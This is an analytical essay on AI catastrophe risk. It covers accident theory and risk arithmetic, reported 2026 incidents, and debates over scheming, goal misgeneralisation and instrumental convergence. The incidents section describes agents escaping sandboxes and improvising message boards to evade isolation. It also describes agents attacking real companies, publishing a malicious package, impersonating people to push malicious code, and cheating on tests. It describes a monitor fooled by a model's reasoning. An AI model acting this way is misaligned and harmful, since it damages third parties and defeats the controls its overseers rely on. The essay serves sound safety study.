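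Another criticism is that the term "normal accident" makes ordinary negligence seem inevitable. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued that Perrow's theory does not fit even Three Mile Island very well. In 1977 the same type of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators had made a similar mistake. An engineer at the company that built both reactors had urged it to warn its other customers, but no adequate warning went out. On this account, the accident was foreseeable. An AI accident that looks like an unforeseeable combination of failures may also turn out to have followed a similar incident.

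### Yearly risks and shared causes

To say how likely such accidents are, people often borrow two calculations from reliability engineering. The first adds up a small risk over time. Suppose that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.2% every year. The chance of getting through one year safely is then 0.998, and the chance of a catastrophe at some point in a century is

1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18, or about 18%.

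Over a thousand years, the cumulative risk is about 86%. This supports the accident view, because a risk too small to notice in any one year can become large if nobody removes it.

The result holds only if the annual risk stays the same. If the risk starts at 0.2% but falls by a fiftieth of its value every year, because people learn from smaller accidents, the total over a century is about 8%, and it never reaches 10% over any period. If AI becomes more capable faster than people learn to control it, the total over a century is higher than 18%.

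The calculation also assumes that the risk in each year is independent of the others. But suppose there is a 1% chance that advanced AI carries a 20% risk of catastrophe every year, and a 99% chance that it carries none. The risk in the first year is again 0.2%, but the risk over a century is now about 1% rather than 18%, because nearly all the uncertainty is about whether AI is dangerous, and that uncertainty does not grow with time.

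If five safeguards each fail one time in ten, and their failures are independent, all five fail together once in 100,000 times (0.1⁵). Suppose instead that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a shared cause that disables all five, such as a power cut or a mistaken belief on which they all rely. This shared cause occurs once in 100 times (0.1 × 0.1), so all five fail together about a thousand times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Adding a sixth safeguard with the same weakness would barely reduce the risk, but halving the share of failures that come from the shared cause would halve it.

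Engineers call this the beta-factor model. It is deliberately crude, since real shared causes often disable only some of the safeguards. Like any estimate based on random failure, it is also unreliable against an adversary, such as an AI agent that keeps trying. A barrier that stops 99.9% of attempts has about a 63% chance of failing at least once in a thousand attempts, even if the attempts are blind. The chance is higher if the agent learns from each failure or passes what it learns to other agents.

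Experience can correct such estimates for ordinary accidents. Airlines fly millions of flights a year, so investigators can count crashes and see whether a new rule reduces them. Nobody can do this for human extinction. To be 95% confident from experience alone that the yearly risk is below 0.2%, people would need about 1,500 years without a catastrophe. Even that record would be questionable evidence, because if a catastrophe had happened, nobody would be left to examine the record. Philosophers disagree about how much this matters. An estimate of the risk of a one-off catastrophe expresses someone's degree of belief, and two well-informed people can differ by a factor of a hundred with no experiment to settle it.

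Researchers can at least study the smaller failures that could grow into a catastrophe, but Sienicki and Sienicki warn that evidence of an initial failure does not show that the later steps towards extinction would follow.

### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026 AI developers began to disclose failures of this smaller kind. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability and placed the models in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no direct access to the internet. The models escaped and searched for material that would help them pass the test. OpenAI described them as "hyperfocused" on this narrow goal.

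The announcement led Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with the company that built the tests had left them connected, so they did not have to break out. One model took several hundred rows of data from a real company with the same name as its fictional target. Another published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. After a wider search, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January.

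The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given its agents internet access to see what they could do under realistic conditions. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and posed as several invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

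Meta confirmed in early August that one of its models had breached another company's systems during a cybersecurity test, according to MarketScale's *Frontier AI models are actively breaching systems during testing*. In a milder case, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, used an accidental internet connection to look up the answers to a test, according to SoftwareReviews' *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026).

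By September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of suspected incidents, according to sources cited by Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. Any step that an outside evaluator would consider problematic counted as an incident, including failed attempts and steps in tests where researchers were trying to provoke misbehaviour. Most had caused no known harm outside the companies. Developers also do hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even a low rate of misbehaviour produces a large count. In one set of tests, for example, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs, though Anthropic had designed those tasks to be impossible to solve from inside it.

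Observers disagreed about the significance of these incidents. In ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026), Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, pointed out that people have been attacking computers for as long as the internet has existed. He also noted that OpenAI needed to raise money, and that investors take stories about dangerous models as a sign that the models are powerful. His suspicion is reasonable, since much of the evidence comes from the developers, but AISI, which doesn't sell models, reported similar behaviour.

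### Misconfiguration

The explanation closest to the accident view is that people set up the tests badly. Experts interviewed for Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) blamed preventable weaknesses in the test environments. In July Anthropic similarly judged its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Its models had received false information about where they were, and Anthropic thought this had led them to treat real companies as part of the exercise. After AISI's disclosure, an OpenAI spokesperson said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the tests took place under "conditions that do not reflect ordinary use."

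If this reading is right, agents should behave well once someone corrects the set-up, and should stop when they learn their targets are real. Some evidence supports the first prediction. In its August technical report, OpenAI said its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when it repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT.

Parts of the report also resemble a case study by Perrow. OpenAI attributed the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". Some of the test's tasks were impossible, the models kept working for a very long time, and agents that should have been isolated found messages from one another. A service that OpenAI had provided partly to keep agents off the public internet was central to how they reached it. Similarly, the Fermi reactor's safety feature blocked its coolant.

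The incidents also had shared causes. All four of Anthropic's took place in tests built by the same partner, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence. A second layer would not necessarily have been independent. When Anthropic later tested a new automated monitor on records of the incident with the malicious package, the monitor missed it. The model had written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted that reasoning, so both failed for the same reason, as in the beta-factor calculation.

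### Purposeful behaviour

Misconfiguration explains how most of these agents got online, but it is a weaker explanation for what they did there. In the three main disclosures, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment, Anthropic's had been given internet access by mistake, and AISI's had permission to use the internet. In all three cases, some of the agents attacked outsiders to finish a task.

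An agent's behaviour is purposeful, in the sense used here, if it keeps working towards the same result by another route when something blocks the first. The agent need not be conscious or malicious. Faulty equipment does not normally behave this way, but OpenAI's agents fit the definition well. In early July staff discovered that agents had compromised a shared service, so they took it offline and fixed the weaknesses they had found. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way to pass messages and reach the internet.

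The agents' behaviour also varied with the difficulty of the task. No model had ever solved 198 (22%) of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's test, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. This supports both readings, since impossible tasks are a fault in the test, but the agents responded by looking for ways round them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned task.

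AISI's results also suggest that the set-up alone was not responsible, because different models behaved differently in the same exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unauthorised action in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35, and the other five models did so in none of their 44. AISI had misconfigured some of the instructions so that the task seemed impossible by legitimate means, but in some runs agents broke the rules even though they had everything they needed. The rates are only a rough guide, since most of the actions belonged to one long sequence by a single agent, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

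Anthropic ran the most direct test. In September it reported that it had restarted its models at various points in the recorded incidents and altered the evidence they saw. If Mythos 5 had attacked real systems only because it thought they were simulated, stronger signs of reality should have stopped it. Those signs made it more likely to mention possible harm but did not meaningfully change what it did until they became unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the history of the task were much more likely to recognise it as real. Anthropic changed its view, concluding that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue and that it had relied too heavily in July on the models' stated beliefs.

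Not every model behaved this way. Claude Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission, and it attacked significantly less often when Anthropic added clues that it didn't have permission. An internal research model stopped on its own when it realised that its target was real. Anthropic presented this as an encouraging sign in July, but when it later restarted the model from earlier points in the run, the model usually continued the attack, so its good behaviour may have been luck. Even though the agents consistently pushed towards the solution, whether a particular run ended in harm could therefore depend on small chance differences along the way.

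The agents acted with a purpose, but a limited one. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond the exercise, and OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test, not to take over the company. Researchers quoted by Axios still think that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The argument about power-seeking AI depends largely on a separate question, which is why training produces agents that pursue success in unwanted ways.

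### Haste

The remaining interpretation is that people were to blame because they moved on before they had finished checking. The Decoder found it striking that at least a week passed between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's discovery that its own models were responsible. OpenAI's August report showed that warning signs had appeared much earlier. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June, an alarm led staff to a test in which agents were using the same kind of board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. After the problems of early July, OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests within two days of taking the compromised service offline, when the leaders responsible for handling incidents still did not understand what the messages between agents meant.

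This resembles the Davis-Besse episode more than an unforeseeable combination of failures. It differs sharply from the carrier deck, where one missing tool was enough to stop flying. OpenAI has since adopted a similar rule that staff should pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false. It estimates that its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. In July it had said that stricter controls would come "at the cost of research velocity", which suggests that it had kept controls looser partly for the sake of speed.

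Anthropic's account of its training also supports this reading. By the spring of 2026 it was producing training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, faster than it could check them. It stopped making changes for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use. Even after that, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Anthropic suspects that such flaws contributed to the incidents, and tested this by training a model on 80 flawed environments. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. None of the publicly available Claude models tested in the same simulations misbehaved as much.

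It is harder to show that anyone was in a hurry. The staff who let the June test continue may simply have misjudged it. AISI does not compete with anyone to release a model, yet it kept giving agents open internet access based on a judgement made for earlier, weaker agents, and it admits it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. So checks can fall behind when the technology improves quickly, even in an organisation with no product to launch. Internal records of people skipping checks to meet a deadline would be much better evidence of haste, as would a finding that developers who leave more time between models have fewer incidents per test run. If the rate fell only when developers changed how they train their models, and not when they allowed more time for checks, purposeful behaviour by the agents would be the better explanation.

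## The argument that an AI's goals would be effectively random

The agents that attacked outsiders in 2026 were trying to finish tasks that people had set them. A more serious worry is that training could give a powerful AI goals that nobody set. One reason for expecting this, which usually goes by the name of the counting argument, treats training almost as a blind draw from all the goals an AI could have:

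1. Training picks an AI's goal from a vast space of possible goals.
2. Most of the goals that fit the training data conflict with human survival.
3. Nothing in training selects strongly for the rest.
4. So the AI will probably have a dangerous goal.

A goal fits the training data if an AI with that goal would score well in training. This is a weak test. An AI that wants to help people will answer questions well, but so will an AI that wants to cover the Earth in paperclips and expects its developers to change its goal if it answers badly. The same reasoning applies to a huge number of other goals. The claim that most of them threaten human survival relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals give an agent the same reasons to seek power.

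If the argument is sound, the catastrophe would result from an AI steadily pursuing a goal it had acquired by chance.

### From possible minds to probable ones

The argument grew out of a claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, in *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008) that all humans occupy a tiny dot in an enormous space of possible minds. He suggested that two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia. A trillion bits can specify 2 to the trillionth power different minds, so any claim about all of them has that many chances to be false. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* repeats this picture and concludes that the answers to most questions about AI may depend on the design.

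Yudkowsky's moral was that people should not generalise about all minds. This counts equally against the beliefs that every sufficiently intelligent machine would be kind and that every one would be murderous. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later used the name "orthogonality thesis" for a similar claim, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Both claims are about which minds could exist, not which ones developers are likely to build.

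In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges traces how the claim about possibility became one about probability. A later statement of the orthogonality thesis includes the warning that "a superintelligence with a randomly generated utility function", meaning a random ranking of outcomes, would do nothing worthwhile with the galaxy. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". Gyges thinks only a random draw from a huge space of possible preferences could justify the word "vanishingly".

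Gyges compares this argument to a creationist one. Creationists calculate the odds that a working protein would assemble itself by chance, get a number like one in 10¹⁵⁰, and conclude that evolution is impossible. They leave out natural selection, which keeps small improvements and builds on them. The comparison is fair to anyone who infers a probability directly from the size of the space of possible goals, but less fair to the 2025 book, which also makes an argument about how training works.

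*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) gives the most careful version of the counting argument. Carlsmith uses "scheming" to mean performing well in training in order to gain power later. Suppose that developers reward a model for collecting gold coins. To score well, a model that isn't scheming must want gold coins, something that nearly always comes with them, or the reward itself. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, provided it sees good performance in training as a means to that goal. More possible schemers than non-schemers would therefore score well. The conclusion of what Carlsmith calls the "strict" counting argument is that training will probably produce a schemer.

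Carlsmith does not accept this conclusion as it stands. Most arrangements of car parts are not a car, but factories still build cars. And if a city has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, a diner isn't necessarily ten times as likely to be eating Chinese food, because he may prefer Mexican. Carlsmith relies on a "hazy" version of the argument, which he admits is "unprincipled and informal". He argues that many different goals would lead to scheming and nobody has a strong account of why training would avoid them all, so the possibility deserves substantial weight. He put the chance of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model somewhat better than humans, trained with the standard methods of the time.

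### The overfitting parallel

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope answered Carlsmith in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), an essay on their blog AI Optimists. They gave an argument with the same structure but an obviously false conclusion.

A neural network overfits when it memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. To do well on new examples, a network must learn something quite specific, whereas an overfitted network can respond to them in any way at all. There are therefore far more ways to overfit than to generalise, so the counting argument implies that training should nearly always produce overfitting.

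Their example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible answers to each. After the network has learned the 992 sums in its training set, there are 19,999 to the power of 99,999,008 ways to fill in the rest, a number with about 430 million digits. Practically all of them get most of the new sums wrong, yet real networks learn to add.

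Networks can represent a great many bad solutions, but ordinary training avoids them. Other researchers have found some of these solutions by deliberately rewarding networks for failing on new data. In one experiment, these networks were nearly perfect on the training set but no better than chance on new examples, while a network trained normally got 98.5% of the new examples right.

Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that people should give every possible outcome the same probability if they have no reason to favour any of them. This works for dice because people make dice to behave that way. Elsewhere, the answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities. They cite the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's puzzle about a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to 2 centimetres, where nothing else is known about the factory. If every length is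 equally likely, the chance that the next cube has a side under 1 centimetre is 1/2. But the cubes' volumes range up to 8 cubic centimetres, and a cube with a 1-centimetre side has a volume of 1 cubic centimetre. If every volume is equally likely, the chance is 1/8, so the principle gives two incompatible probabilities for the same event.

Anyone applying the principle to AI faces the same choice. They could count goals, patterns of behaviour, or settings of the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They could defend counting goals by arguing that goals are more basic than behaviour. Belrose and Pope reply that a neural network is unlikely to have a separate part that holds its goal. On their view, it learns many habits that suit different situations, and "goal" is a label people use to summarise the resulting behaviour. They put the chance that scheming emerges by itself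 at perhaps 0.1% or less.

That estimate goes further than their argument. If counting cannot predict what training produces, this removes a reason to expect scheming, but it does not show that scheming is rare. They would need evidence about what training favours to show that, and they offer some briefly. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour drastically in response to subtle signs that it could escape.

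### Carlsmith's reply, and what to count

Carlsmith replied that Belrose and Pope had left out two of his report's arguments, both about the path that training takes. In the first, a model picks up an ambitious long-term goal early on because the goal happens to produce good results. It later comes to understand that it is in training, and realises that performing well will protect the goal. In the second, the model reaches this understanding while it has a goal that earns good but imperfect scores. Further training favours changes that raise the score, and the smallest such change may be to turn the model into a schemer. Neither argument depends on every goal being equally likely. But the number of goals still matters somewhat, especially in the second argument, because the more schemer-like goals there are, the more likely it is that one lies close to the model's existing goal.

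He also defended the hazy argument. If one of a thousand people in a town is a murderer and nothing else is known, it seems reasonable to spread suspicion widely, despite the paradoxes of the principle of indifference. Before anyone had trained large networks, it would have been reasonable to take overfitting seriously too. The later discovery that networks generalise well ruled out overfitting, but it did not obviously rule out scheming, because a schemer, unlike an overfitted model, understands new situations well and pursues the same goal in all of them.

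This seems right, and it limits what the overfitting parallel can show. Success on new addition problems is evidence that a network has learned to add. Good behaviour in new situations is likewise evidence that a model has learned to behave well in situations like those, but it is weaker evidence about why the model behaves well.

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who had made a counting argument before Carlsmith, answered the parallel differently. He thought that Belrose and Pope should have counted networks rather than functions, because many different networks can implement the same function. Suppose that a memory holds 1,000 bits. A short program for addition might take up 100 of them, and the other 900 could have any values without affecting the result, so the memory can hold this program in 2⁹⁰⁰ ways. A table of memorised answers might take up 600 bits, leaving 400 to determine what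 happens on every other sum, which gives 2⁴⁰⁰ possibilities. There are then 2⁵⁰⁰ times as many ways to generalise as to memorise, so the counting argument no longer falsely predicts that networks will memorise.

But this makes it a different argument, because simple solutions now get far more weight than complicated ones. In a later round of comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, written after the 2025 book came out, one reader asked what the counting still added to the argument. The reader gave the example of a biased coin that lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses. Almost all possible guesses about its chance of heads are wrong, but a guess near 0.6 is almost certainly close. Another reader answered that dangerous goals would still get more weight, because "pick a goal at random" is a simpler instruction than any description of helpfulness. A third thought that dangerous goals outweigh the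 others on any reasonable weighting.

The reader with the biased coin replied that the same reasoning would also rule out things that work, such as chatbots that learn to follow instructions from English examples and then do so in many languages. Nobody in the exchange had measured the weights. A schemer also has to do extra reasoning about when to behave and when to defect, and Carlsmith guesses that this disadvantage substantially outweighs the advantage of having a simpler goal.

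### The evolution analogy

Yudkowsky and Soares rely more on a comparison with evolution than on an explicit count. Natural selection favoured only traits that helped people to pass on their genes, yet people enjoy ice cream and use condoms. Nobody who knew only what evolution was selecting for could have predicted that people would like ice cream. Their book argues, in a chapter called "You Don't Get What You Train For", that developers will likewise be unable to predict what a trained AI will want once it has new powers and options.

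If the comparison between evolution and AI training works, it suggests that an AI's goals would not be random. People like ice cream because sugar and fat were scarce and valuable to their ancestors, and nearly everyone has the taste. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) uses the same comparison to explain why learners end up with proxies, which are goals that usually go together with the intended one. Food and love are easier to pursue than the largest possible number of descendants, and they provide feedback much more often. Evolution therefore selected consistently for the wrong thing, which is a more worrying precedent than a random outcome.

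Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reject the comparison between training an AI and natural selection. They have a stake in the matter, because they work at Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say that its work will destroy the world. They mainly object that natural selection can only change the genome, which holds little information compared with the brain and nothing that a person learns during life. Gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, adjusts every parameter directly, which they think is more like how a brain learns. For example, a child who grows up where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably come to think so too.

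They also mock the step from "many possible goals" to "probably a bad goal". Many motives could explain why a colleague brings home-made cookies to the office, including a plan to poison everyone, and perhaps most of the possible motives aren't generous. Nobody takes the poisoning theory seriously without specific evidence. The analogy works well against an argument that only counts possible goals. But people trust the colleague because they know a lot about why humans bake, and they have much less experience of why a superhuman AI would be helpful.

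The objection about precision also has a limit. Direct control over every parameter lets training correct the behaviour it measures, but it does not tell developers how the model will behave in situations that never came up. Another response to the book, *selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient*, suggests that training for a particular task resembles selective breeding more than natural selection. Breeders mostly get the traits they choose, and the side effects, such as bulldogs' difficulty breathing, follow from those choices and recur across the breed.

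Gyges adds that developers start from human text and earlier models and move from there in fairly small steps, so most possible minds are irrelevant because nobody has a realistic chance of building them. Even some people who still defend the counting argument give it little weight. In an online discussion in May 2026, one of them put the chance that a random superintelligent network would be friendly at one in 10⁹⁹⁹⁹, then raised it to about 20% for a network trained on human text and perhaps 50% after further training. On these numbers, which he made up for illustration, the final estimate depends almost entirely on the training.

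### The coin experiment

The best-known example in this debate of a trained system with the wrong goal comes from an experiment by Langosco and colleagues. They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left end of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earned points. During training, it was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still handled the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

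The agent had apparently learned to move right. To check that it wasn't looking for the end wall instead, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent went through all 114 times it reached the wall.

Later work confirmed the result. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. An untrained baseline that only moved right, with some random jumps, got it in 55.50%, because the coin is often in its path. The small difference may just reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

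When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at going for it, and more randomness helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and others, found that agents whose training coins were spread over the rightmost fifth of the level could find coins anywhere. A maze task needed more variation. When the reward, a piece of cheese, always lay in the top right corner, agents learned to go to that corner, and they kept relying on location until the researchers had scattered the cheese over quite a large area.

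These were small networks playing arcade games, so they are not a direct guide to how today's models behave, but they are evidence on whether an AI's goals would be random. Countless strange goals would have fitted the training levels, including those with a randomly placed coin, but the agents did not end up with one at random. When Langosco and colleagues repeated the training from different random starting points, the behaviour was consistent. In another test, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in the reward favoured colour over shape, so the preference for colour must have come from the network, the training method or the way the game presented the objects.

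### Twenty bits

Suppose that one possible goal in a million is safe and that all goals are equally likely before training. Each bit of selection that training provides for safe goals doubles the odds that the AI's goal is safe. Since 2²⁰ is about a million, 20 bits would raise the chance of a safe goal to about one half. Ten bits would raise it to only about one in a thousand, and 27 bits to above 99%.

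Twenty bits is very little. Carlsmith considers a far worse ratio, with 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every goal that isn't schemer-like. If each step of gradient descent provided one bit, 100 steps would offset that ratio, and a large training run may have more than a million steps. The size of the space of goals is therefore weak evidence about which goals an AI would end up with.

A step provides these bits only if it treats safe and unsafe goals differently. If an AI with a safe goal and an AI with an unsafe goal would give the same answers to a billion questions, those answers leave the chance of a safe goal at one in a million. In CoinRun, a level with the coin at the right-hand end provides no bits for "get the coin" over "move right", because both earn 10 points. A level with the coin somewhere else does provide some. If 2% of 100,000 training levels were like this, there would be 2,000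 of them.

A more varied set of tasks helped because the agent could not pretend to have the intended goal. A schemer that understood its situation would fetch the coin wherever the developers put it, as long as it believed that they were training it. Extra variety might then provide no bits of selection. The selection would have to come from tests that the schemer cannot recognise as tests, from methods that reveal what the network is computing, or from the disadvantage of having to do the extra reasoning that scheming requires.

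It could also come from the training method's inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. A bias of 20 bits towards safe goals would offset the one-in-a-million ratio without any help from the data, while a bias against them would make them even less likely. The agents that always ran to the right had such a bias, and it favoured the wrong goal. This casts doubt on the premise that nothing in training selects strongly among the goals that fit the data. Training probably does, but researchers cannot yet reliably say which goals it favours in a highly capable AI.

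"Random" therefore fairly describes how little anyone knows about the goals that training would select, but it is misleading about training itself. Someone with ten similar keys might give each a one-in-ten chance of opening a door, although the same key will open it every time. The distinction affects the overall risk. If ten developers each face a 10% chance of producing a dangerous goal, and their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one does so is about 65%. If they all use the same method and its bias determines the goal, that chance is only 10%, but a bad bias would give all ten systems a dangerous goal.

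## The argument that the danger is directed by the AI's own goals

Even if training gave an AI its goal by luck, what the AI did next could be predictable. Some researchers expect AIs with very different goals to behave in similar ways. An AI with the goal of making paperclips and one with the goal of proving theorems would both do better with more computers, and neither could do anything once someone had switched it off. This idea is called instrumental convergence, and the counting argument also relies on it. If the idea is right, it matters much less which goal training happens to produce.

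### From any goal to power

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). His example is a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. It can't win games while switched off, so it has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off. It could play better with more computing power, so it has a reason to acquire some, perhaps by breaking into other machines. It would also win fewer chess games if someone changed its goal to winning at draughts, so it has a reason to guard its goal. Omohundro expected these aims to appear in any sufficiently advanced AI, even though nobody had put them there, unless its designers took steps to counteract them.

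Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) lists five things that would help an AI achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations: staying in existence, keeping the same goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. The claim allows for exceptions. For example, an AI whose only goal was to be switched off would have little use for any of them.

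It takes several premises to get from here to a catastrophe:

1. The AI cares how the future turns out and makes plans to influence it.
2. Whatever it wants, it is more likely to succeed with more resources and less interference.
3. It is capable enough to notice this and act on it.
4. Its plans conflict with what people want.
5. It can overcome their resistance.

If all of these are true, the AI takes control, and would have done so with almost any other goal. The conflict does not require hostility. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. They could settle on red cubes, but if either project might fail for lack of energy, they compete for it.

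### What Turner and colleagues proved

The claim that power helps with almost any goal was informal until Turner, Smith and colleagues published *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They studied agents in a simplified world with a finite number of states. A reward function gives each state a number, its reward, and an optimal agent acts to collect the most reward over time.

Suppose an agent faces two doors. The left door leads to a room it can never leave, which represents being switched off. The right door leads to a corridor with three more rooms, and the agent can settle in any of them. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four rooms, and 18 of them put the highest reward behind the right door. So three quarters of these reward functions lead a patient agent to avoid being switched off. With 999 rooms on the right, the share would be 99.9%.

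Turner and colleagues proved a general version. Suppose that the long-run outcomes open to an agent after one action include a copy of those open to it after another action, and some extra ones. However someone assigns rewards to the outcomes, at least as many ways of shuffling those rewards favour the action with more outcomes as favour the other. The paper defines the power of a state *s* as

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)].

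R(*s*) is the reward at *s*, V\*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect from *s* onwards, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to future rewards. E is the average over reward functions. If each room's reward is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the left-hand room has a power of 1/2, and the corridor has a power of 3/4 because the agent can choose the best of three rooms from there.

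The theorem assumes that the agent is optimal and sees its whole world. Turner and Tadepalli later extended it to many agents that are not optimal. But both results count reward functions, and developers don't choose rewards at random. Someone who rewards an agent for going left has picked one of the six orderings in which going left is best. The theorem also doesn't show that an agent with more options would harm anyone.

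### Objections to instrumental convergence

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examined the idea in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) by imagining an AI with randomly chosen desires and working out what decision theory implies about its choices. He found that it would tend to favour choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires and give it more options later. He found no tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. He concluded that these tendencies at best weakly support the view that superintelligent machines would probably cause a catastrophe.

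Gallow's result fits the example with the doors. The agent goes right because there are more rooms there, and with three rooms on each side it would have no general preference. A defender of the argument can reply that nobody plans to build an AI with random desires. Companies want AI systems that win contracts and run businesses, and money and computers help with both. This is a good reply, but a defender who makes it gives up the claim that almost any goal would lead an AI to seek such resources. The argument then depends on which goals training produces.

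Grace doubts that AI systems would pursue any goal consistently enough for the argument to hold. In theory, a perfect maximiser would take every opportunity to achieve its goal. One with the goal of keeping a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit might build a mining empire to pay for better heating. An ordinary thermostat also pushes the room towards 68 degrees, but it never looks for new ways to do so. Grace thinks many useful AI systems could be closer to the thermostat, including one that tidies a house by following a huge number of simple rules. If maximisers are as dangerous as the argument implies, customers have a reason to avoid them, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who help the company succeed in unforeseen ways.

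Grace also questions whether small errors in an AI's values would be disastrous. People's values differ too, and most people could accept a future that someone else had shaped. Image generators learned what human faces look like from examples and almost never leave out the nose. An AI that learned human values from examples might end up close enough. She acknowledges that this argument would fail if the AI only pretended to have the values its developers wanted, because its real values could then be almost anything.

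In 2022 Grace described what the world might look like if she was right about goals. Customers would mostly want systems that turn an input into an output, like the text and image generators of the time, and companies would have no trouble building systems that were not agents. Developers have since put much effort into agents that work alone for long periods, so this part of her scenario looks less likely. Such agents may still remain far from maximisers.

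In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry objects to the word "goal". He distinguishes the drives of evolved creatures, including a deep impulse to survive, from the narrow targets that people give to machines. He argues that deceiving a predator helps an animal survive and reproduce, while a deployed language model gains nothing by deceiving anyone. Boudry accepts that AI systems copying themselves in the wild could evolve real drives over millions of rounds of selection, and he supports a ban on releasing such systems. He agrees with the AI scholar Jerry Kaplan that a superintelligent AI that had not evolved this way would just wait for input.

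But Omohundro's robot has no survival instinct either. It resists being switched off because it would win fewer games, so its lack of evolved drives does not make it safe. Boudry's stronger argument is that the goals of today's systems are short-sighted. An AI whose only goal is to finish a task by tonight has little use for power next year. One reader replied that agents already pursue goals for about an hour at a time and that this period doubles roughly every seven months. And OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in pursuit of a goal as narrow as passing a test.

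### Pleasing the grader

In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually automated, scores a model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. This can happen without the model aiming for a high score or even having information that a score exists. But a model that can work out how training works could learn to aim for the score itself, which researchers call reward-seeking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this from reward hacking, where a model gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend. A model that could cheat on a coding test, but doesn't only because it predicts that the grader would detect it, is reward-seeking without reward hacking.

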